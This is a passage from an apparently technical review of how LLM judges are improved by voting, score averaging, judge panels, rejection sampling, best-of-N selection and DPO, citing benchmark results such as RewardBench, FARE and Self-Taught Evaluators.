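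In an overall assessment, the judges compared the responses two at a time. In a constraint assessment, they checked each constraint separately and ranked the responses by the share of constraints each one met.

| Votes | Qwen-3-32B, overall | Qwen-3-32B, by constraint | GLM-4.6, overall | GLM-4.6, by constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.129 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.298 | 0.297 | 0.460 |
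| 5 | 0.165 | 0.296 | 0.302 | 0.484 |
| 7 | 0.163 | 0.298 | 0.304 | 0.484 |
| 9 | 0.158 | 0.294 | 0.293 | 0.480 |

Five votes improved Qwen's overall ranking correlation by 28%, but from a very low base: it rose from 0.129 to 0.165. If there are no ties, this means the judge went from ordering about 56% of pairs correctly to about 58%. GLM-4.6's rise from 0.270 to 0.302 is also a gain of less than two percentage points in pairs ordered correctly.

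The values in all four columns drop when the number of votes increases from seven to nine. The arithmetic above predicts a decline once voting can no longer improve results on the easier items, but drops of 0.004 to 0.011 are small enough to be noise. Wen and colleagues describe the gains as saturating, which is a safer interpretation than a real decline.

Other changes mattered more than voting. When GLM-4.6 checked constraints without reasoning first, its correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.284, a drop more than twice the best gain from voting. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 without voting, and people reached 0.755. The judges were much worse at spotting violated constraints than at confirming satisfied ones. If a judge overlooks the same violation on every attempt, voting won't correct the error.

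A few votes seem worth taking when the judge's output is random anyway. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several models three times and compared their ratings with human judgments. The most common rating was more accurate than a single run was on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than even the best of the three runs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how many runs a vote needs before its outcome settles. A single run gave the same verdict as the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching that majority 90% of the time took about three runs on average, and 95% took eleven. The study recommends 10 to 20 runs when confidence matters and perhaps 50 for close calls in important comparisons. This is sensible advice for getting a repeatable verdict, but the study compared verdicts with the judge's own majority, not with a gold label. On the harder items in the earlier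 example, the majority of 50 runs is usually wrong, and extra runs would make the vote more likely to match it.

### The mean and the most common score

Summing scores gives the same ranking as taking their mean, while self-consistency takes the most common score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two approaches using four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats. They read the probability the judge gave each possible score, rather than sampling repeatedly, and used either the most likely score or the probability-weighted mean. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

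Most of the advantage of averaging scores over taking the most likely one comes from breaking ties. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, but the means are 7.4 and 6.2, so averaging clearly favors A.

When GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 9 without a rationale, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the mean score favoured the better answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as half right, so using the mean should raise accuracy by $0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.5)$, or about 3.7 points. The actual gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, ties account for 6.7 points of a 7.1-point gain.

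The mean helps less when the judge writes a rationale first:

| Judge scoring single answers | With rationale: most likely score | With rationale: mean | No rationale: most likely score | No rationale: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

After a judge writes a rationale for a score, it gives that score most of the probability. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4% when it wrote a rationale. Prometheus 2 is the most relevant case here because it is an SFT judge. Without a rationale, using its full distribution of scores instead of only the most likely score improved accuracy by 9 points, but this gain almost disappeared when it wrote a rationale first.

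For a judge that writes no rationale, reading the probabilities once is also better than voting. With enough samples, the mean of the sampled scores would approach the mean that the probabilities already give, so extra samples would only add computation. With rationales, each sample can argue differently, so repeated sampling could recover some of the lost spread. Wang and colleagues didn't test that, but the gains from summing DeepSeek-GRM's scores are consistent with it.

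The mean and the most common verdict differ much less when the judge has only a few verdicts to choose from. The choice of when to combine results from the two presentation orders then matters more. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. It scored 56.7% on RewardBench when they took its most likely verdict for each order and then combined the verdicts, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. The judge often favoured one position, but did so more strongly when the better answer was there.

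### Panels of different judges

A user can also collect one vote from each of several different models, hoping that they won't share the same consistent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models labelled items from three natural language inference datasets. In two of them, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and the most common of these was the gold label.

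On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula behind Bay and Yearick's correlation ceiling, the nine judges therefore provide $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
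|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel should have reached about 94% accuracy on the main dataset. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as weighting the more accurate judges more heavily, closed at most 11% of the gap. On RewardBench, where the judges compared answers in pairs, the panel had 2.0 effective votes, so the problem isn't limited to language inference.

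Kohli concludes that larger panels can't replace independent evaluation. This seems right, but comparing a panel with the best single judge is somewhat unfair, because a user without gold labels doesn't know which judge is best. The average judge on the main dataset scored about 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average.

Some of the shared errors may also be defensible. Kohli drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, and nine judges all pick the second, their choices count as nine correlated errors even though nearly half of the people agree with them. The prediction for independent judges accounts for how much people disagreed, but not for which minority label people favored.

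*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, found a similar correlation but a better outcome. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between two configurations from the same model family and at 0.34 between two from different families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helped more than giving an existing judge a new prompt.

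### Confidence from repeated runs

The share of votes for the winning verdict is an obvious measure of confidence. If nine of ten runs agree, a user might assume the verdict has a 90% chance of being right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on several judges, including some fine-tuned with RL (the J1 models in the table). It compared vote share with two methods that need less compute. One asks the judge to state its confidence as a number. The other uses a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict is right.

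The table gives the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy on questions with objectively correct answers. Lower is better.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Share of votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.039 |

The share of votes did worst for all four judges, despite needing about ten times as much computation as the probe. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the same kind as the test items. Its results were mixed on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. It did worse than the share of votes on RewardBench for five of the six main judges, but it did better on JudgeBench, which is much harder.

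Radharapu and colleagues found that most judges' confidence was best calibrated at about ten runs, and that the judges tended to become overconfident with more runs. This is surprising at first, because the winner's average share of the votes falls as runs increase, starting from 100% with one run.

The mixed test set from earlier shows how both can happen. With one vote per item, average confidence is 100% and accuracy is 65%, a gap of 35 points. With seven votes, confidence falls to 79% and accuracy to 64%, which narrows the gap to about 14 points. With 25 votes, confidence is 76% and accuracy is 58%, so the gap widens to 18 points, and it approaches 25 points as more votes are added. More votes give a better estimate of how often the judge repeats a verdict, but the judge's most frequent verdict is wrong on the harder half of the items.

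The same arithmetic may explain why voting made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident. If a judge gets an item right 90% of the time, the majority verdict over many votes is almost certain to be right, but the votes give it a confidence of only 90%. A judge with few hard items will therefore look underconfident. This fits the JudgeBench results, where Qwen 32B was more accurate than Llama 70B (79.7% compared with 64.4%). GPT-OSS-20B had the same accuracy as Qwen 32B and would be a useful check, but the paper describes it as underconfident in one place and overconfident in another.

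Agreement is also a fairly weak sign of correctness outside judging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per case. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least informative for the most consistent model, which reached roughly 80% agreement or more on 77% of its science entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

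*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a formal version of this result and adds that calling a judge more often does not change its bias.

A split vote is also poor evidence that people would disagree about an item, because the spread of a judge's scores depends heavily on how the user runs it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, having GPT-4o write a rationale cut the spread of its scores by more than half, though this has no effect on how much human raters disagree. Using a panel of different models doesn't solve the problem either, since Kohli found that correlated errors severely limit how well a panel reflects human disagreement. Anyone who wants gold labels to record that disagreement will probably need several human raters.

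### Votes as training data

Voting removes errors that come from sampling noise, but it doesn't change the judge's weights. On the next item, the judge will make its consistent errors again, and the user will have to run all the extra judgments again. Errors caused by something missing from the judge's training set are likely to be consistent, so voting is a poor remedy for the weakness that Silva and colleagues attribute to SFT.

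The weights change only if a developer trains on the results, as Trivedi and colleagues did when they built preference pairs from majority scores. The judge could then learn to give in one attempt a verdict that previously took several. But the training labels would also include the judge's consistent errors. In the mixed example, the judge is wrong 60% of the time on the harder items, and the majority of 25 votes is wrong on about 85% of them. A judge trained on those majority verdicts would learn to make these errors every time.

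## Selecting the best of N judgments, with and without an answer key

A vote gives every judgment the same weight, so it can't get an item right when most of the judgments are wrong. Best-of-N can, if the scorer ranks a good judgment above the bad ones. During training, the gold label can act as the scorer, as in rejection sampling. Once the judge is in use, there is no gold label, so another model has to score the judgments.

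Selecting judgments by gold label has produced some of the strongest open judges, without any training on wrong judgments. Selecting them with another model has a weaker record, and a model that looks accurate across a whole test set can still be bad at picking the best of N judgments.

### Self-Taught Evaluators

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2024), an early and influential example, trained a judge without human preference labels. The researchers started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 20,582 user requests that called for reasoning. For each request, Mixtral, an open model, wrote an answer, then wrote a slightly different request and a good answer to that one. The second answer should be worse for the original request, so the researchers could label the first answer as better. OffsetBias used a similar method.

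The current judge then wrote 15 judgments of each pair. The researchers removed the judgments with the wrong verdict and kept one of the others at random. If all 15 were wrong, they discarded the item. They balanced the remaining items so that each position won equally often, and fine-tuned Llama on them with SFT. The new judge wrote the judgments for the next round, and each round of training started again from the original Llama weights. (Mixtral supplied the judgments for the first round.)

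| Judge | RewardBench | Chat-Hard part | Reasoning part | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 75.4% | 58.9% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| Round 1 | 83.9% | 69.0% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 79.1% | 83.9% | 78.9% |
| Round 5 | 88.3% | 84.2% | 81.0% | 78.9% |

The final judge gained 13 points on RewardBench and slightly beat a judge trained the same way on human labels, which peaked at 87.0%. Voting over 32 judgments raised the final judge's score to only 88.7%.

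The gain on RewardBench probably overstates the general improvement. The category that improved most, Chat-Hard, draws heavily on LLMBar, which includes off-topic answers made in much the same way as the training pairs. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by about one point. On HelpSteer2, another set with human labels, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

The labels assume that an answer to the altered request is a worse answer to the original request, but sometimes it is just as good. When all 15 judgments go against the label, the judge may be badly wrong or the label may be. The rule discards the item in both cases, which helps keep bad labels out of the training set but also removes the items the judge could learn most from.

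Wang and colleagues at Meta expected the training set to grow from round to round, because a better judge produces correct judgments for more items. They call this an automatic curriculum. An item can only enter the training set once the judge gets it right at least occasionally.

### What the filter keeps

Suppose each judgment of an item has the correct verdict with probability $p$, independently of the others. The filter drops the item if all $N$ verdicts are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$.

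| Chance that one judgment is correct | Lost with 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 15 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 66% | 46% | 19% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 17% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that knows nothing is right half the time. An item with a 5% success rate is therefore more than hard. Something in it reliably misleads the judge, perhaps a wrong answer that reads better than the right one. With eight samples, the filter loses two-thirds of these items. (On a five-point scale a 5% success rate is less extreme, because a random score is right 20% of the time.)

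At 50%, the filter keeps nearly everything, but the surviving judgment may have reached its verdict by luck.

Ambiguous items also pass easily, each with an argument for only one side. Over many similar items, the labels will fall on both sides, so the judge could still learn to choose each side half the time, but every judgment it writes will sound sure. A count of verdicts may therefore not show the damage.

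Real yields are close to this arithmetic. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used rejection sampling on a task in which a model decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Qwen3.5-9B gave the recorded verdict at the first attempt on 78.0% of 7,191 items. Another 32 samples per failure produced the recorded verdict at least once for 78.8% of the failures. If every failed item had the same success rate, that rate would be just under 5% per sample. The true rates surely vary, but many of the judgments recovered this way must contradict what the model concludes nearly every time. Gemma-4-31B, a larger model, recovered only 19.1% of its own failures with eight samples each.

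People had marked the relevant passages in the contracts, which also allows a rare measurement of how often a correct verdict comes with poor support. When Nayakanti and colleagues selected the first judgment with the correct verdict, 17% of the selected judgments cited none of the marked passages. The figure fell to 10% when they preferred judgments whose quotations appeared in the contract, so a simple check on the rationale can evidently remove some judgments that reached the right verdict by luck.

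SFT on the selected judgments raised accuracy from 74.7% to 79.7%, while SFT on the bare verdicts, a much simpler method, raised it to 89.6%. The two models were about equally good at citing the right passages. The comparison used one training run per method on one dataset, so it doesn't settle which method is better. But it agrees with the results from Trivedi and colleagues, whose verdict-only judge beat their SFT judge with rationales on RewardBench.

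A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons in ordinary chatbot comparisons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3-mini picks the better response, but partly because that response labels its ads "Under 100 Characters" and uses emoji. It doesn't check the length or detect that the other response leaves out the product's name. Its rationale matches none of the four reasons a human expert gave, while a rationale from the larger o3 matches three.

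*Judging the Justification* (2026) has a similar case, in which a judge wrongly endorses a calculation in one response but still prefers the other, correct response. If the judge trains on this text, it learns to approve the error.

Repeated training on correct verdicts may make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues on the Qwen team found that agreement between a judge's reasons and human reasons declined when RL rewarded only the verdict. Rewarding the reasons as well raised agreement from 25% to 37%. Their experiment used RL instead of rejection sampling, but both methods get the same information from a gold label. The measure is strict, since a judge may have a valid reason that the human rater didn't write down.

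### FARE: the same filter on millions of items

The best case for SFT comes from large training sets. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million items to train two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B. The items cover five tasks, including pairwise comparison, scoring a single answer and finding the wrong step in a solution. The labels come from people, stronger models, answer keys and errors the researchers inserted with a program. Twelve models wrote the answers for much of the new material, so the judges saw many kinds of mistakes.

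The researchers split the data into batches of 50,000 items for the smaller judge and 250,000 for the larger one. For each batch:

1. The current judge writes four judgments of every item.
2. The researchers keep one correct judgment at random, and discard the item if there is none.
3. They remove the rationale from a fixed share of the kept judgments (40% for the smaller judge and 60% for the larger), so that part of the training concentrates on the verdict.
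4. They fine-tune the judge on the result and move on to a new batch.

This method continues from the latest weights, whereas Meta's method starts again. The judge also writes its own training text, which avoids the mismatch between teacher and student that J4R gives as the reason for its poor SFT result.

If the judge gets an item right 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that four samples will include no correct judgment and the item will be lost. A very large dataset partly makes up for this. Of 100,000 such items, about 18,500 would survive, although they would make up a smaller share of the training set than of the original data. In FARE-8B's training, each batch started with the items that had four correct judgments and ended with those that had only one. This order raised the model's score from 53.4 to 58.0 on ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution,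 but made little difference to pairwise judging.

The table compares the FARE judges with their starting models and with judges trained with RL. PPE Correctness contains answer pairs with an objectively correct choice, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors despite differences in style.

| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
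| Starting model for FARE-8B | 48.3% | 40.6% | 60.5% | 78.1% |
| FARE-8B | 55.7% | 51.1% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| J1-8B (RL) | 42.0% | – | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| RM-R1-14B (RL) | 46.9% | 43.7% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| Starting model for FARE-20B | 59.4% | 50.5% | 71.7% | 89.9% |
| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 57.1% | 74.4% | 90.5% |
| J1-70B (RL) | 60.0% | – | 72.8% | 82.7% |

The FARE results are the strongest evidence that SFT on a judge's own correct judgments can compete with methods that also use its wrong ones. FARE-8B beat J1-8B on every test they share, and FARE-20B beat the much larger J1-70B. Neither FARE judge trained on wrong judgments, so these results suggest that a judge doesn't need them to generalise.

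But the comparison with RL judges overstates the method's benefit, because the starting model for FARE-20B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, already came within about a point of J1-70B on two tests and beat it by seven on RM-Bench. The gains over the starting models are a fairer measure, at 5 to 10 points on the first two benchmarks and 1 to 3 on the others. The judges gained more on When2Call, a test of whether a model chose the right tool (21 points for FARE-8B and 15 for FARE-20B), but the training data included preference pairs from When2Call.

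The data requirements also differ greatly. J4R used RL on about 10,000 pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter judge that scored slightly above FARE-8B on JudgeBench. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce did not run RL or DPO on the FARE data, so the judgments they threw away might have helped.

The smaller judge's rationales seem to be of limited value. FARE-8B's average on five pairwise benchmarks rose from 66.0% to 69.2% when it gave a verdict without a rationale. FARE-20B barely changed on these benchmarks but fell from 84.4 to 73.3 on ProcessBench when it could not reason first. The filter may have taught FARE-8B to write rationales that accompany correct verdicts but contribute little to them, or a small model may gain less from reasoning about a comparison.

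### Majority answers in place of an answer key

A developer without gold labels can create them by taking a vote among a model's own answers. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, did this for a judge of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and had it answer each short-answer question 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, they treated the most common one as the better answer and paired it with a different answer chosen at random. For captions and other open questions, they instead had the model insert false details into one of its own responses.

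The judge then compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers kept its judgments only if it chose the supposedly better answer both times. Random guessing would pass this check one time in four, compared with one in two for a single verdict. They repeated the whole cycle four times. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53.6%. On a second benchmark the gain was smaller, from 49.9% to 53.9%. The share of data that passed the filter grew from 19% to 43%. The Meta researchers had expected this kind of growth from their own method.

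In the two categories where short answers matter most, judges trained on pairs built from majority answers scored 8.6% and 9.5% higher on average than judges trained on pairs built from the correct answers. Lin and colleagues at Meta found that more of the majority pairs passed the filter. When they cut the majority set to the size of the other, the advantage shrank but remained.

They suggest that a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and give an example in which one response adds a digit to a number in an image. The judge correctly picks the other response, but praises its description of the font and never mentions the digit. Selecting judgments by majority label would let this lucky one through just as easily as checking them against an answer key.

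The higher survival rate may come from wrong answers that the model repeats often enough to pass the threshold of five. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 16, the right answer 4 times and other wrong answers 4 times. The majority answer passes, although it is wrong. If the researchers draw the alternative from the other eight answers, it is correct half the time, and the label is then reversed. Otherwise both answers are wrong and the label is meaningless. With only two possible answers, a wrong majority always reverses the label, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out formally.

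The filter gives little protection against these errors, because the judge starts from the same model that gave the answers. A model that usually gives the wrong answer to a question will probably also choose it when judging, so the bad item passes the filter. With an answer key, the judge would reject the correct answer and the researchers would discard the item. Majority pairs may therefore pass more often partly because they match the answers the model already tends to give. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the majority can be wrong but don't report how often it was.

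Studies of models that answer questions, rather than judge answers, give some idea of the risk. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. When RL rewards agreement with a wrong majority, the wrong answer becomes more common, wins later votes by a wider margin, and becomes harder to correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes using a majority answer as a positive label only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. Lin and colleagues' threshold, a mild version of this rule, removes items on which the model is unsure but keeps those on which it is consistently wrong.

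Training on majority votes works better than these risks suggest. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation, based on measurements of how individual responses would change the weights of five models under RL. Wrong votes on different questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancelled out over a batch, and the total update pointed in almost the same direction as one based on the correct answers. Training on correct answers still gave better final results on new questions.

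The explanation depends on errors being unrelated from one question to the next, as wrong sums on different math problems mostly are. A judge's errors often share a cause, such as a preference for longer or more polished answers. Majority labels that are wrong for such a reason would all push the weights the same way, and a larger batch wouldn't cancel them. Wilson and colleagues didn't test judges, but their result gives a reason to trust majority labels less for judging than for mathematics.

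### Choosing when there is no answer key

Once a judge is in use, a second model can read several judgments of an item and pick the best. The simplest case shows what this requires. Suppose the judge writes two judgments, each correct with probability $p$. When one is right and the other wrong, the selector picks the right one with probability $a$. The selected judgment is then correct with probability $p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$, which differs from a single judgment by

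$$p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

This is the earlier formula for a vote of three, with $a$ in place of $p$ in the last factor. Selection can therefore help even if the judge is usually wrong about an item, as long as the selector is better than chance at telling right judgments of that item from wrong ones. If the judge gets an item right 40% of the time, a selector with $a = 0.6$ raises accuracy on it by 4.8 points, while a vote of three lowers it by the same amount.

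A selector that misses the same errors as the judge will have a low $a$ on the items where it is most needed. Trivedi and colleagues' judge did not improve when it selected among its judgments by rating them itself, but DeepSeek-GRM improved with a separate filter trained on judgments labelled right or wrong.

Developers usually check a selector by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading. It studies a judge choosing among answers rather than judgments, but the selector's task is the same.

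Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. Three came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The measure of success is recovery:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the chosen answer} - \text{quality of a random answer}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random answer}},$$

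where each quality is an average reference score over all prompts. Choosing at random gives 0% and always finding the best answer gives 100%.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

The two measures can disagree, as this invented example shows. Two answers to an easy question have reference scores of 0.90 and 0.80, and two answers to a hard question have 0.40 and 0.30. A judge gives them 0.85, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.40, in that order. The correlation over all four answers is 0.96 because the judge scores both answers to the easy question well above both answers to the hard one, but it picks the worse answer to each question.

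Landesberg's data have a milder version of the same problem. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation falls to 0.27. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of a part between prompts and a part within them, and the part within prompts contributes

$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06.$$

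The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random could still have an overall correlation of about 0.4.

Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
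| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation is lower within prompts for every judge, though the best judge still recovers most of the possible gain. Landesberg accepts the reference scores as given but notes that they are only a proxy for quality, so the ranking of the judges is somewhat uncertain.

Easy comparisons inflate a judge's scores further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, even though it was no better at choosing among the four serious answers.

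Ties cause much of the loss. GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. Asking which of two answers is better reduces ties, and on 7,000 pairs it raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of these pairs were easy, but when GPT-5 had given both answers the same score and their reference scores differed, direct comparison still found the better answer 78.5% of the time. Averaging five scores per answer helps less, raising accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4% on 500 prompts.

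Direct comparison lost its advantage when the judge compared every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, and GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far above the 21.0% in the main study, and Landesberg doesn't explain the difference. These results are therefore too unstable to justify recommending either method.

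Selection can work very well when a strong judge has something definite to check. Xu and colleagues used the FARE judges to choose among ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to competition mathematics problems from MATH. Llama's most likely answer was correct 24.7% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 53.5%. Selecting with FARE-20B raised accuracy to 50.8%, and selecting with FARE-8B raised it to 35.7%. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, FARE-20B raised a larger Llama's accuracy only from 45.4% to 46.9%, while perfect selection would have reached 62.6%. FARE-8B lowered it to 43.9%.

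The N candidate judgments of an item all come from the same judge. In Landesberg's closest test to this setting, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The exact figure means little with 24 prompts, but answers from one model are often similar and hard to rank. A filter for judgments could likewise predict correctness well over a whole test set just by recognising which items are easy. The useful test is to give the filter one right and one wrong judgment of the same item and count how often it prefers the right one.

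## Training on wrong judgments as well as right ones

DPO and RL use the wrong judgments that rejection sampling throws away. Given roughly the same starting model and items, judges trained with DPO or RL usually beat SFT judges, often by more on unfamiliar material. But most of the comparisons also change something else, such as whether the judge reasons before its verdict or which model wrote the judgments. Several of the best judges were trained with SFT and then DPO or RL, so using the methods in sequence works better than choosing between them.

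### The same samples with and without the wrong ones

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) came close to the ideal experiment in *Generative Reward Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write judgments of answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons on general requests. They trained one judge with SFT on the judgments that reached the right verdict, and another with DPO on pairs of right and wrong judgments. They trained a third with SFT on verdicts without rationales. The two judges that wrote rationales each decided every test item by a vote over 32 judgments.

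| Judge | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama, with rationales | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% |
| SFT on its own right judgments | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| SFT on verdicts alone | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| DPO on its own right and wrong judgments | 73.9% | 81.9% |

(The paper gives two figures for the untuned model on RewardBench.)

SFT on the model's own right judgments brought no improvement, while adding the wrong ones with DPO gained 6.5 points on familiar material and 4.8 on RewardBench. This is better evidence for using wrong judgments than Trivedi and colleagues' comparison, because both judges here were trained on the same kind of samples. But the verdict-only judge, which was also trained without wrong judgments, did about as well as the DPO judge on UltraFeedback and closed over a third of the gap between the SFT and DPO judges on RewardBench.

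The verdict-only judge did much worse when Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a narrower dataset covering mathematics, code and logic. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the DPO judge scored 87.2%, the untuned model 76.6% and the verdict-only judge 70.8%. On the other parts, the DPO judge scored 75.0%, only three points below the untuned model's 78.0%. Because the DPO judge also wrote rationales and the verdict-only judge didn't, we can't tell how much of its advantage over that judge came from reasoning and how much from training on wrong judgments.

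The source of the right judgments mattered even more than the choice between SFT and DPO. In another test, Mahan and colleagues ran three rounds of SFT with rejection sampling. A different model wrote the judgments for the first round, and the judge wrote its own for the next two. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Author of the first round's judgments | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
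| The same 8B Llama | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| A 70B Llama | 77.1% | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 75.6% | 78.3% |

The final scores range over 15 points, three times the gap between SFT and DPO. The judge that started from GPT-4's judgments reached 71.7% on UltraFeedback, only about two points below the DPO judge, without training on any wrong judgments. Mahan and colleagues don't explain why accuracy fell nearly 14 points over two rounds in which the judge trained on its own text, and they understate the fall when they describe the 70B Llama's effect as somewhat worse generalisation.

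They also tried showing a model the right verdict and asking it to write a rationale. SFT on these rationales matched DPO on held-out items from both training sets but did worse than the untuned model on RewardBench. They hypothesize that such rationales differ from what the judge would write itself, so it can imitate them on familiar items but falls back on reasoning it wasn't trained on when the items are new.

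### Sending the hard items to DPO

Auto-J's training set excluded every item that GPT-4 judged incorrectly. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* describes a way to keep such items. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in both orders. If it chose the right answer both times, the item went into the SFT set with GPT-4o's judgment. Otherwise, the item became a candidate for DPO.

For those harder items, the SFT-trained judge wrote six judgments each, and the researchers paired the right ones with the wrong ones. The resulting judge, RISE-Judge, has 32 billion parameters and learned from 20,000 examples in each stage. A separate test of the stages gave these scores on RewardBench:

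| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no judge training | 87.0% |
| SFT only, from the base model | 87.7% |
| DPO only, from the Instruct model | 91.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 92.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came with DPO. However, the hard items were used only for DPO, so the gain may have come from those items rather than from the wrong judgments. A comparison with SFT on the right judgments of the hard items would show which, but it is missing. It would have taken little extra work, because the judge had already generated those judgments. Doubling the DPO data to 40,000 examples made little further difference.

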